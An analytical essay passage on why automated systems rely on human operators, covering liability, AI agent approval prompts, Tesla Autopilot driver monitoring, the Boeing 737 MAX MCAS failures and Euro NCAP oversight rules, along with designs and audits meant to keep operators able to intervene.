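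*Walters* shows the legal value of the disclaimer, but not why OpenAI wrote it. Terms of use are legal documents, so we can reasonably infer that limiting liability was one purpose. OpenAI could equally have added the line under the chat box to inform users. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticise the effect whatever the motive, arguing in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many approaches to AI safety end up passing responsibility to front-line developers or the tools' users.

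AI agents often ask the user for permission before taking an action. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93 percent of these prompts. It warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

As with overridden drug alerts, a high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because most requests may be harmless. To measure oversight, a company would have to know what share of harmful requests users refused. If users refused 7 percent of requests at random, they would stop only about 7 percent of the harmful ones.

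Anthropic's response to the problem counts against a simple liability explanation. It introduced a mode in which software approves most actions and blocks those that look dangerous. A company that mainly wanted a record of the user's consent would have had a reason to keep the prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) also reports that experienced users let the agent run without individual approvals about twice as often as new users, but interrupted it more often. Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could be better supervision, or they may have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder work.

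Approving each action becomes harder as agents do more. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles dozens of a researcher's messages an hour, answering some, declining others and arranging meetings. If she approves every action, she loses most of the benefit of having the agent. If she only looks at overall patterns, she may not notice a harmful one until the damage is done. Baum and colleagues conclude that she also needs to set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask. In their view, this arguably fits Article 14 of the EU AI Act, although the article's stop button and override suggest a person who reacts to what the system does.

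Reviewers can also accomplish little even when they have enough time. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and one described it as "like a chore". Midway through, their main complaint was that they could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

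For the first two months, the tutors' comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students. In week nine, the researchers used the comments to revise the assistant's instructions and gave the tutors a better interface, with filters and a way to share conversations. Nearly all the tutors then felt more competent, but they still doubted that their reviews mattered. Faas and colleagues concluded that a better interface could not make up for the missing link between a correction and the system's behaviour.

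The study was small and measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. But it identified a kind of formality that a minimum review time would not prevent. The tutors read whole conversations and wrote considered comments, yet for two months the assistant kept answering students as before.

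## How strong is the evidence that liability causes these designs?

Cigna's hurried reviews saved it money, and Uber delayed its car's emergency braking to avoid false alarms. Fear of lawsuits doesn't seem to explain either choice, so anyone who blames liability for a design has to ask whether ordinary motives like these explain it better.

| Explanation | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|
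| Legal exposure | Lawyers asked for the feature, or the design changed when the law did |
| Cost | The company chose the cheaper of two workable parts and switched when the better one became affordable |
| Marketing | The company dropped alerts, limits or training that put customers off |
| Approval rules | The design falls just inside a category that regulators treat leniently |
| Technical limits | The operator does what the software cannot, and the task disappears as the software improves |
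| Sincere belief that a human adds safety | The company tested whether operators could do the job and changed the design when they couldn't |

Several of these motives can favour the same design. A prompt for the driver to confirm each lane change is easy to build, may help the carmaker in court, and lets the driver check for traffic the sensors have missed.

The best evidence of motive is a document or testimony in which someone involved in the decision says that legal advice was the reason for it. A design change soon after a change in the company's exposure to liability is nearly as good, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. Comparing companies under the same law can show that liability does not dictate a design, but it rarely shows why any company chose the design it did. The weakest evidence is that a design helps its maker in court.

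### What engineers and lawyers have said

Some of the most direct testimony comes from makers of small aircraft. Peterman (1994), in *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment*, reports that fear of failure-to-warn claims produced so many warnings that they lost their impact. Warnings in prescribing software similarly multiplied and lost their impact after lawyers reportedly advised vendors not to leave out drug interactions.

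Legal exposure also led at least one aircraft manufacturer to delete useful advice from its manuals. Some manuals had explained how a pilot without instrument training could keep control after straying into cloud. Lawyers argued that this advice might encourage such pilots to fly into cloud on purpose. Deleting it left pilots who entered cloud by accident less prepared.

Peterman also describes a company that moved its landing gear and flap controls to match a recommendation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The company then faced a claim that the new position had "confused the pilot". A manufacturer that expects such claims has a reason to keep a familiar layout, even if a better one exists.

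Peterman's industry wanted less liability, and he names neither the companies nor the lawsuits. But he is specific about the manuals, identifying the legal argument and the information that disappeared from them.

Two people from the car industry disagreed about how much lawsuits affected design. In *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*, Castaing (1994) asks whether the courts design cars and answers "in part, yes". He argues that a company may delay an improvement because a jury could treat a quick change as an admission that the old design was faulty. An engineer's memo proposing better brakes could become evidence against the brakes already on sale. By the same reasoning, a company might hesitate to record that drivers ignore one of its warnings.

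Babcock (1994), a General Motors lawyer, takes the opposite view in *Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry*, writing that lawsuits over design affect engineers developing a car far less than federal safety rules do. Juries give no reasons, reach their verdicts years after the design work and contradict each other. One jury might fault a company for not putting the fuel tank on the left, another for not putting it on the right, and a third might accept it where it was.

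This is a good argument against attributing a particular piece of hardware to the threat of lawsuits, but it applies less well to warnings. Engineers may not learn from a verdict where to put a fuel tank, but a lawyer can easily advise them to add another warning.

In *Matters of Ethics, Trust, and Potential Liability for Autonomous Systems*, Brill, Bliss and colleagues make the broader claim that designers thinking about a duty to warn have given modern systems too many alarms. Their example is the low tyre pressure light in cars, but the problems they cite with it come from outside temperature, damage by tyre-fitting machines and dead sensor batteries. These technical faults don't show whether lawyers influenced the design.

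Lawsuits may make better documents hard to find. Peterman reports that engineers reworded their notes with future trials in mind, and that some companies destroyed any records they had no legal duty or business reason to keep. Legal advice is also usually confidential. The lack of a memo is therefore only weak evidence that liability played no part in a design, though it is not evidence that liability did play a part.

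### Did Tesla solve liability with a turn signal?

In May 2015, before Autopilot's release, the Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla's cars would change lanes by themselves only after the driver used the turn signal. Jalopnik's *Tesla Thinks Turn Signals Could Limit The Liability Of Self-Driving Cars* quotes the Journal as saying that the driver would thereby take "responsibility for the consequences". Other outlets ran headlines suggesting that Tesla had solved the liability problem.

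The evidence for this motive is thin. Jalopnik attributes it to Tesla, but the passage it quotes is the reporter's explanation. Autoblog's *Tesla autopassing tech could get by regulations with turn signal activation* (2015) traces the report to unnamed insiders but quotes none of them on why Tesla chose the design. Engadget's *Tesla thinks turn signals will solve liability in semi-autonomous cars* (2015) says that keeping the driver involved might also spare owners a special registration. Tesla may also have wanted the driver to check the next lane.

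Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called the headlines "silly". His *Tesla and Liability* explains that several parties can be liable for one crash, including the driver, the owner, the carmaker, a sensor supplier and a map provider. A driver who signals may take on some responsibility without relieving Tesla of its own.

Smith also doubted that the signal would keep drivers attentive. If Autopilot was a Level 2 system, its driver might go a long way without changing lanes and become distracted. Tesla could foresee this, and a victim's lawyer could point to better ways of checking on drivers, such as tracking their eyes. If Tesla was instead offering a Level 3 system, it could be liable when the car failed to drive safely without supervision. In Smith's view, the only real way to solve the liability problem is to prevent injuries.

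The *Benavides* verdict later supported part of this analysis, since the jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash in which the driver accepted that it was his job to watch the road. But Smith had not asked Tesla why it chose the turn signal. His article shows that the signal offered weak legal protection, but Tesla may still have chosen it for that purpose, since companies can adopt a defence that turns out not to work.

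### Carmakers under the same law

Every carmaker that sold driver assistance in the United States was subject to American product liability law, but they supervised drivers differently. In 2019, Tesla relied on a steering-wheel sensor and set few limits on which roads its system could be used on. General Motors used a camera to check whether drivers were facing the road and let Super Cruise work only on highways the company had mapped. If liability law dictated weak monitoring, General Motors would probably have chosen it too.

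The law can still help explain why all the companies told drivers to supervise, since they all had a legal reason to. But this evidence is also weak, because the engineering definition of Level 2 already requires a driver who supervises.

Companies may also respond differently to the same risk. Stanford CIS's *Obviously Drivers Are Already Abusing Tesla's Autopilot* reports Smith's view that more risk-averse carmakers were slow to introduce automated driving because liability questions were unresolved. One company might therefore wait and add safeguards, while another releases its product early and relies on warnings.

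Liability is a less useful explanation if it can produce both a camera and a steering-wheel sensor, because something else must then explain which one a company picks, such as its tolerance for risk or its commercial plans. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* alleged a commercial reason, that Tesla wanted to keep collecting driving data.

A better test would compare one carmaker's interfaces in countries with different levels of exposure to liability. Castaing writes that in 1992 Ford faced more than 1,000 product liability cases in the United States, while Ford of Europe faced one. He uses this difference to argue that safety does not depend on lawsuits, since European companies such as Volvo and Mercedes were leaders in safety technology. He does not compare the warnings or controls in Ford's American and European cars. Such a comparison would also need to account for differences in safety regulations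 between the two markets.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators did obtain internal documents about motive in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX. They show that Boeing relied on pilots to correct its automation, but mostly because of training costs and certification.

The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) says MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and one sensor measured too steep an angle. The pilot could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but it acted again five seconds later if the measured angle stayed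 high.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The crew repeatedly countered it before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed all 157 people on board.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told them to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Pilots could therefore recover from the fault, but Boeing could not assume that a third pilot would be in the cockpit.

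In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it at once and follow a memorised procedure. It therefore rated the hazard "major". Before the crash of Flight 447, Airbus had given the same rating to the loss of airspeed readings.

Boeing's simulator tests made the pilots' job easier than it would be in a real failure. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might activate MCAS. On the accident flights, the bad sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of so many alerts on the crew. In its guidance, the FAA had allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly,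 and had not clearly told manufacturers to consider multiple alerts.

Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not report the test to the FAA, though no rule required it to. This was a single test, but it weakens the explanation that Boeing chose the design because it sincerely believed in pilots' abilities.

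Training costs explain the design of Boeing's 737 MAX better than liability does. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator sessions. In 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the two models. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure puts the potential cost at nearly $400 million, a figure that appears to include aircraft Southwest had only an option to buy.

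This goal affected the interface and what pilots knew about it. After a 2013 meeting, a Boeing employee wrote that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed. In 2014, another employee worried that adding new alerts would jeopardise the promise of no simulator training. Boeing also left out a backup airspeed calculation, partly because of its cost and the risk of extra training.

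Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Boeing's managers disputed parts of its account. Michael Teal, the chief engineer for the MAX, said he did not recall MCAS ever being a training concern. He and the programme's general manager said they were largely unaware of the Southwest contract. But an email Teal sent in May 2013 listed MCAS among the risks to the training goal, so the evidence for that goal does not depend on the contract.

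Fear of failure-to-warn claims would have given Boeing a reason to describe MCAS in the manual and add alerts about it. Boeing did neither, so any such fear was weaker than its wish to avoid extra training. After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA tended to blame the pilots. A company can therefore use its operators as a moral crumple zone after an accident even if it did not design the system for that purpose.

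### Small aircraft after 1994

A change in the law makes it possible to study liability without guessing at motives. In 1994, Congress barred most product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft (those with fewer than 20 seats) once an aircraft was 18 years old. About 70 percent of the fleet was already past that age.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the age limit as a natural experiment. It compared accidents among aircraft on either side of the limit, before and after the law, while allowing for differences between models, years of manufacture and calendar years. Losing the right to sue was associated with about an 11 percent lower chance of an accident. For every 10,000 aircraft, that would mean about 66 accidents a year instead of 74.

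They then looked only at aircraft that turned 18 after the law passed, and found a similar fall of about 12 percent. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared. They also compared only 17- and 19-year-old aircraft and found a fall of about 15 percent, but it was not statistically significant. The main estimate in the published version of the study was 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

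Their proposed explanation is that owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer recover damages from the manufacturer. Pilots of exempt aircraft flew less at night and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

The study cannot show whether liability produces bad interfaces, because an aircraft has the same controls, displays and original warnings the day after it turns 18 as the day before. Helland and Tabarrok can attribute the change to the people flying the aircraft because the interface stays the same. A study of interfaces would have to compare the cockpits and manuals that companies produced before and after 1994. Even so, the law might have had little effect on new designs, since makers could still be sued over every new aircraft for 18 years.

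The result is still relevant to whether people take more care when they bear more of the loss. Pilots already risk their lives in a crash, so it is surprising that losing the right to sue changed their behavior at all. But most of the changes the study measured were in decisions a pilot can make before takeoff, such as whether to fly at night. These changes do not show that a person would stay more alert during hours of uneventful monitoring.

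Liability may also have affected cockpits by keeping new ones off the market. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability expenses for small aircraft rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. It estimates that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90 percent, and that the fleet aged as a result, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. If this is right, many pilots kept flying with old equipment because manufacturers were selling far fewer new aircraft. There was also a recession in the early 1980s, which may account for some of the lost sales.

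### Can legal exposure improve an interface?

Liability seems to encourage product innovation when its costs are low to moderate and discourage it when they are very high, according to *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, a study in the Journal of Political Economy. At the average level, liability costs raised research and development, relative to a company's size, by 15 percent. The extreme costs that Nelson and Drews describe would fall at the harmful end of that range. But the study measured research and new products in manufacturing generally, so it does not show that the extra work made machines easier to supervise.

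Peterman, a critic of the system, concedes that lawsuits made aircraft engineers pay more attention to how parts fail and how occupants survive a crash. He also thinks engineers who had to defend their work in court became better engineers. But he concludes that little, if any, of the improvement in small-aircraft safety came from litigation.

Several companies have improved their designs or supervision after accidents. Tesla did so after the Williston crash and again in its 2023 recall, and Uber did so after Elaine Herzberg's death. Boeing redesigned MCAS and, in January 2020, began recommending simulator training for all MAX pilots.

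These changes show that better designs were feasible, but they are hard to credit to lawsuits. A fatal crash brings investigators, regulators and bad publicity as well as legal claims. Tesla's 2023 changes followed a federal defect investigation, and Boeing made its changes while regulators kept the MAX grounded. Tesla had also limited drivers to five strikeouts before the *Benavides* verdict, so the verdict cannot have caused that change, although the prospect of such a verdict might have contributed.

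Smith gives an example in which the link to liability would be clearer. American carmakers must generally make their cars reasonably safe even for people not wearing seat belts, and some states restrict a carmaker's right to tell the jury that an injured person was not wearing one. A company in those states may struggle to shift the blame to a careless passenger. Smith reported in 2015 that some developers of automated cars planned to solve this by preventing the car from driving itself until everyone had buckled up. This feature would protect passengers as well as the company, because wearing a seat belt cuts the chance of death or severe injury by about half.

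## Which designs keep an operator able to intervene?

Designers can change the operator's task or check that the operator is doing it, instead of relying on warnings. A car that won't drive itself until everyone has buckled up applies the same idea to seat belts. The right design depends on what the operator lacks, which may be attention, involvement, an understanding of the system, independent judgment or practice.

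### Checking that a driver is paying attention

Carmakers use three main kinds of sensor for driver monitoring.

| Sensor | What it detects | How a driver can satisfy it without watching the road | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering force | Turning force on the wheel | Nudge the wheel with a hand or knee | Alerts drivers whose hands are on the wheel but still |
| Touch | A hand on the wheel | Rest a hand there while reading a phone | Gives no information about the eyes |
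| Camera | Direction of the head or eyes | Face the road while thinking about something else | Dark glasses or a covered lens can defeat it |

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, recorded how 14 drivers adapted to a steering-force sensor. The drivers had never used such a system, and they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. If Autopilot did not detect enough force on the wheel, it displayed a silent message, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip.

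The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of initial alerts per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, while the number that escalated fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before it made a noise. In the seconds around the initial alerts, the share of time they had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and they looked away from the road more.

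Drivers stopped two-thirds of the alerts by nudging the wheel, occasionally with a knee, and another 14 percent by turning a small dial on the wheel. Neither action requires a glance at the road. In about half of the initial alerts, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. The message appeared on the car's central screen, so it drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road 77 percent of the time just before an initial alert and 56 percent of the time during it.

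Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall may mostly reflect that person's habits. The study also did not compare different kinds of monitoring, so it cannot show whether a camera would have kept these drivers more attentive.

A second study compared assisted with manual driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reported in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which required hands on the wheel, for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than off. The last group had updated attention reminders but was still distracted more than 30 percent of the time it used the system. The researchers had recruited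 that group from frequent highway drivers, so the figure does not show that the update failed.

Driver-facing cameras measure something closer to attention. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which is used to rate new cars for European buyers, counts a driver as distracted after one look away from the road of three to four seconds, or after a total of 10 seconds looking away within 30 seconds. The camera must track the eyes as well as the head, because a driver can face forward while reading a phone in their lap. If very dark sunglasses stop the camera from working, the car must notify the driver within 10 seconds.

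A companion document, Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), grades Level 2 systems. A car that relies only on steering force to detect the driver's hands gets no points for hands-on monitoring. To earn points for detecting distraction, a car must switch its assistance off within 10 seconds if the camera stops working, so a driver can't keep the assistance running by covering the lens. Cars earn a bonus for locking the driver out of the assistance for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. This would close the loophole George McGee used before the Card Sound Road crash, as long as shifting into Park does not count as the end of a journey.

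Euro NCAP also caps a car's score for driving assistance at its score for keeping the driver engaged. If a car earns 90 points for assistance and 60 for engagement, only 60 of the 90 count. Its maker can't then raise the score with better steering unless it also improves the driver monitoring. These ratings aren't laws, but a car with weak monitoring also loses points towards its main safety rating.

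IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 partial automation systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* shows that none earned a "good" rating for driver monitoring, a rating that requires a system to check both the driver's gaze and hands. Even General Motors' camera-based Super Cruise rated poor on that measure. The Tesla software that IIHS tested predates the December 2023 recall.

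European results have been better. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* gave four cars the top grade, "Very Good", and the Tesla Model S, Volvo EX30 and MG ZS a "Moderate". Both organisations grade a car's safeguards, so a high grade does not by itself show that the car crashes less.

Monitoring can also fail on the road. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that an American congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The footage of the 43 drivers suggests that it sometimes doesn't, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing the total number of trips. European regulators had already approved Full Self-Driving, using a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed.

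Stricter monitoring produces more alerts, which drivers may come to resent or ignore. McNamara (2026) reports in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* that Euro NCAP itself has acknowledged that annoying safety technology is a "turn-off". Escalating prompts limit the annoyance by starting quietly, much as tiered alerts interrupt doctors only for serious drug interactions. But drivers in the Tesla study learned to treat the quiet stage as free time.

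### Giving the operator part of the work

A driver who is helping to steer has a reason to look at the road. With shared steering, the car pushes the wheel towards the centre of the lane, and the driver can add force or resist without switching the system off.

Euro NCAP tests how easily a driver can steer while the car's steering assistance is on by turning the wheel at 72 kilometres per hour, as if to avoid a pothole. A car earns full marks for steering effort if the turn takes no more than 2.5 newton metres, or a pull of about 1.3 kilograms at the rim of an ordinary wheel. It earns a further 20 points if the assistance continues through the swerve and resumes automatically after a lane change.

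Shared steering addresses a danger that NHTSA found in Autopilot, which stopped steering when the driver overrode it but maintained the car's speed. Shared steering is also feasible, since 11 of the 14 systems in the IIHS ratings earned a "good" for cooperative steering. The exceptions were Super Cruise and Tesla's two systems.

Shared steering does not guarantee attention, however. Volvo's Pilot Assist was one of the 11, and the drivers who spent so much time eating and using their phones were using an earlier version of it. When the car steers the wrong way, the driver also has to overcome its force to correct its path.

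Another approach is to return a task to the operator at intervals. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation in which automation monitored the engine instruments while subjects did other work. Subjects caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engines by hand for 10 minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more failures than subjects who had used it throughout.

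A car could similarly ask its driver to steer for a few minutes on a quiet stretch of road. But this adds handovers that can go wrong, and drivers who bought the system to avoid steering might switch it off or buy another car. The experiment lasted only 90 minutes, and the benefit might fade over months of use.

### Showing what the system is doing

An operator can't take over a task without knowing which parts of it the machine is handling. Euro NCAP gives up to 20 points for an indicator that stays in the driver's line of sight and shows whether the car is controlling only its speed, both speed and steering, or neither. It gives a few more if a sound or vibration accompanies any loss of assistance. Such a signal could help a driver who has accidentally switched off the automated steering and believes it is still keeping the car in its lane.

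A status light shows that a function is on, but not how well it is working, so some designs display the system's confidence. In a 2013 simulator study, Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers use an automated car in snow, and showed some of them a continuous measure of how able the car was to drive itself. Those drivers trusted the car less than the others did and took control faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking at things other than the road.

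This result is useful, but it depends on the car's software detecting when it is likely to fail. Software can measure how much snow degrades a camera image. But if it mistakes a white trailer for the sky, the display may show high confidence until the car hits the trailer. A driver who has learned to rely on the display could then be worse off than one who never had it.

Early notice has the same limitation. *From semi to fully autonomous vehicles* (Bellet, Cunneen and colleagues, 2019) cites research finding that a transfer of control takes 5 to 25 seconds, depending on distraction and the road. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 150 to 750 metres in that time. A car can easily give 25 seconds' notice that its mapped road is about to end, but not of an obstacle it has yet to detect. The paper describes a sequence in which the interface first informs the driver, then warns them, and acts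 itself if the driver no longer has time. Tesla's "Take over immediately" message does the reverse, because it gives the driver control when the least time remains.

Current tests are lenient about how soon a driver must be given notice of a fault. When Euro NCAP covers a sensor on a moving car, the system can earn most of the points by switching itself off within two minutes. At motorway speed, a car travels 3.6 kilometres in that time.

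### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who review decisions usually have more time than drivers, but they tend to accept the system's answer. Faas and colleagues note that effective assessment requires judgment at least partly independent of the system. Reviewers can help protect that independence by recording their own answer before they see the system's.

Suppose a reviewer answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the machine answers 90 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 cases, they disagree on 26:

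- In 8, the reviewer is right and the machine is wrong.
- In 18, the machine is right and the reviewer is wrong.

The first reviewer and the machine are both wrong in another 2 cases, which nobody will notice. If a second reviewer settles 90 percent of the 26 disagreements correctly, the total is 2 + 2.6 = 4.6 errors, compared with 10 if the first reviewer copies the machine. But the second reviewer must settle more than 69 percent of the disagreements correctly (18 out of 26), or copying the machine would produce fewer errors. The benefit also shrinks if the person and the machine tend to get the same hard cases wrong.

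Asking people for a provisional answer before showing them the AI's requires a full human judgment on every case, and it can make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues tested this procedure in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Radiologists who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Organisations that use this procedure should therefore automatically send disagreements to a second person.

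### Inserting known test cases

The problem in airport security is different because almost no bag contains a bomb. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of the images did.

Because real threats are rare, airports use threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. When the screener spots it and presses a button, the software reveals that it was a test. The tests make apparent threats more common, so screeners have reason to respond to weaker evidence. By the signal detection formula for equally bad errors, raising the frequency of apparent threats from one bag in 10,000 to one in 50 lowers the best threshold for reporting one, expressed as a likelihood ratio, from 9,999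 to 49. The tests also give screeners feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide, and measure how many threats each screener catches.

The tests take time and can increase false alarms, which may lead to needless bag searches. Screeners can also learn to recognise the artificial images, so airports must keep replacing them. A high score shows only that a screener can find the kinds of weapon in the image library.

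An insurer could use the same method by mixing in test claims that independent doctors had agreed it should pay. Doctors who rejected claims in batches, as Cigna's did, would probably reject most of these too, and the insurer could measure how many errors their haste caused. It would have to make sure no test claim led to a real bill. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns and redesigns the work. People doing systemic oversight could act on the test results.

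Drivers are harder to test this way because a carmaker can't put a fake truck on a public road, and a false warning about a truck could cause a crash.

### Practising for failures

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of.

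Airlines have gone furthest with this kind of practice. Since 2019, American rules have required airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls and flying by hand without reliable airspeed, the two problems the crew of Flight 447 faced. Such accidents are so rare that crash statistics may never show how much the practice helps. Simulator time is expensive, so Boeing worked hard to keep it out of the 737 MAX programme. Surprise also matters, because a pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall does not have to work out what is happening.

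Car owners get no comparable training. The volunteers in the Tesla study had half an hour of instruction in a parked car and an hour on the road, probably more than most buyers receive, and they still learned to look away between alerts.

### Removing the human from the safety case

A safety case is the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. If operators can't do what the argument requires of them, the designer can change the system so that it no longer depends on them. The simplest way to do this is to restrict the operational design domain. A system that works only on mapped motorways will never meet a truck crossing at a farm road, but it will be useless to people who live far from a motorway.

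The system can also stop the car safely without the driver's help. Euro NCAP lets a car treat a driver as unresponsive if their eyes stay closed for six seconds, or if they don't look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning. The car should then keep steering and slow to a stop or a crawl. It earns extra points if it can move towards a slower lane first, because a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash behind it. This would protect a sleeping driver far better than another warning sound. It does not help when the car has failed to detect an obstacle, since the car may hit the obstacle before it stops.

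A company can also skip supervised automation. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and its president, David Harkey, compared it to power windows. Driverless cars have a better record. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

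The Waymo figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). Given so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles, which is still far below the human rate. The mileage is too small to compare deaths, because human drivers in the United States would average less than one death over that distance.

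The result shows that a company can operate cars without drivers in chosen areas, using cars it owns and maintains. This does not mean a carmaker could remove the driver from a Level 2 car it already sells, because doing so would make the car more dangerous if someone still has to catch the software's mistakes.

### Auditing one supervisory task

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A company can estimate this reduction before it relies on an operator. In the example below, a driver's Level 2 car is approaching a stationary truck that the car has failed to detect. The car is travelling at 30 metres per second, and the truck comes into view 240 metres ahead, eight seconds away. In the emergency-scene crashes for which NHTSA had video, the hazard came into view an average of eight seconds before impact.

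The driver has to notice both the truck and that the car isn't slowing down for it. A car that normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 30² / (2 × 3) = 150 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. Until the car is 150 metres from the truck, even an attentive driver sees nothing unusual. Stopping with hard braking takes 64 metres, so the driver has 86 metres, or 2.9 seconds, to realise that the car hasn't detected the truck and press the brake. The driver gets no warning here, and people may need two to three seconds just to recognise an explicit one.

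Now suppose the driver looks down just as the truck appears, and needs 2.5 seconds after a distraction alert to look up and brake. If the alert comes after three seconds, the car stops 11 metres short of the truck. Euro NCAP allows up to 4.5 seconds when assistance is on, and if the alert comes that late, the car hits the truck at about 22 metres per second (49 miles per hour). A carmaker can use a shorter limit when another vehicle is close ahead, but that won't help if the car has not detected the vehicle.

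A light on the interface correctly indicates that steering and speed control are on, and it looks the same as it does on every safe approach.

The driver gets almost no practice either. If the car misses a stationary vehicle once every 50,000 miles and its owner uses the system for 6,000 miles a year, the owner will face this about once every eight years.

The success rate the driver needs depends on how often the car fails. If it fails *f* times per million miles, and the company will accept *b* crashes of this kind per million miles, the driver must catch a fraction of at least 1 − *b*/*f* of the failures. The table uses an invented limit of *b* = 0.5.

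| Failures per million miles | Share the driver must catch |
|---|---|
| 200 | 99.75% |
| 20 (one every 50,000 miles) | 97.5% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 0.5 | None |

The students in Skitka's study caught about 59 percent of the events their aid failed to announce. Drivers have more at stake, but a company would need good evidence that they could catch 97.5 percent of such failures. To be 95 percent confident of that, it would have to surprise 119 drivers once each, in a simulator or on a test track, and all of them would have to brake in time. It should also test them only after they have used the system for several weeks, since the Tesla drivers' behaviour changed over a month.

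The driver's task would be easier if, for example, the car normally began to slow 200 metres from a stationary vehicle. The driver could then notice sooner if it failed to slow, and would have 4.5 seconds instead of 2.9. If drivers still fell short in the test, the company would have to improve the car's detection or keep the system off roads where it might meet a stationary truck at that speed.

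## Which liability rules would reward better design?

If a carmaker found in such a test that drivers missed the truck, it would have to pay for better detection or stop selling the system for use on some roads. Whether it runs the test depends partly on who pays for crashes that drivers fail to prevent.

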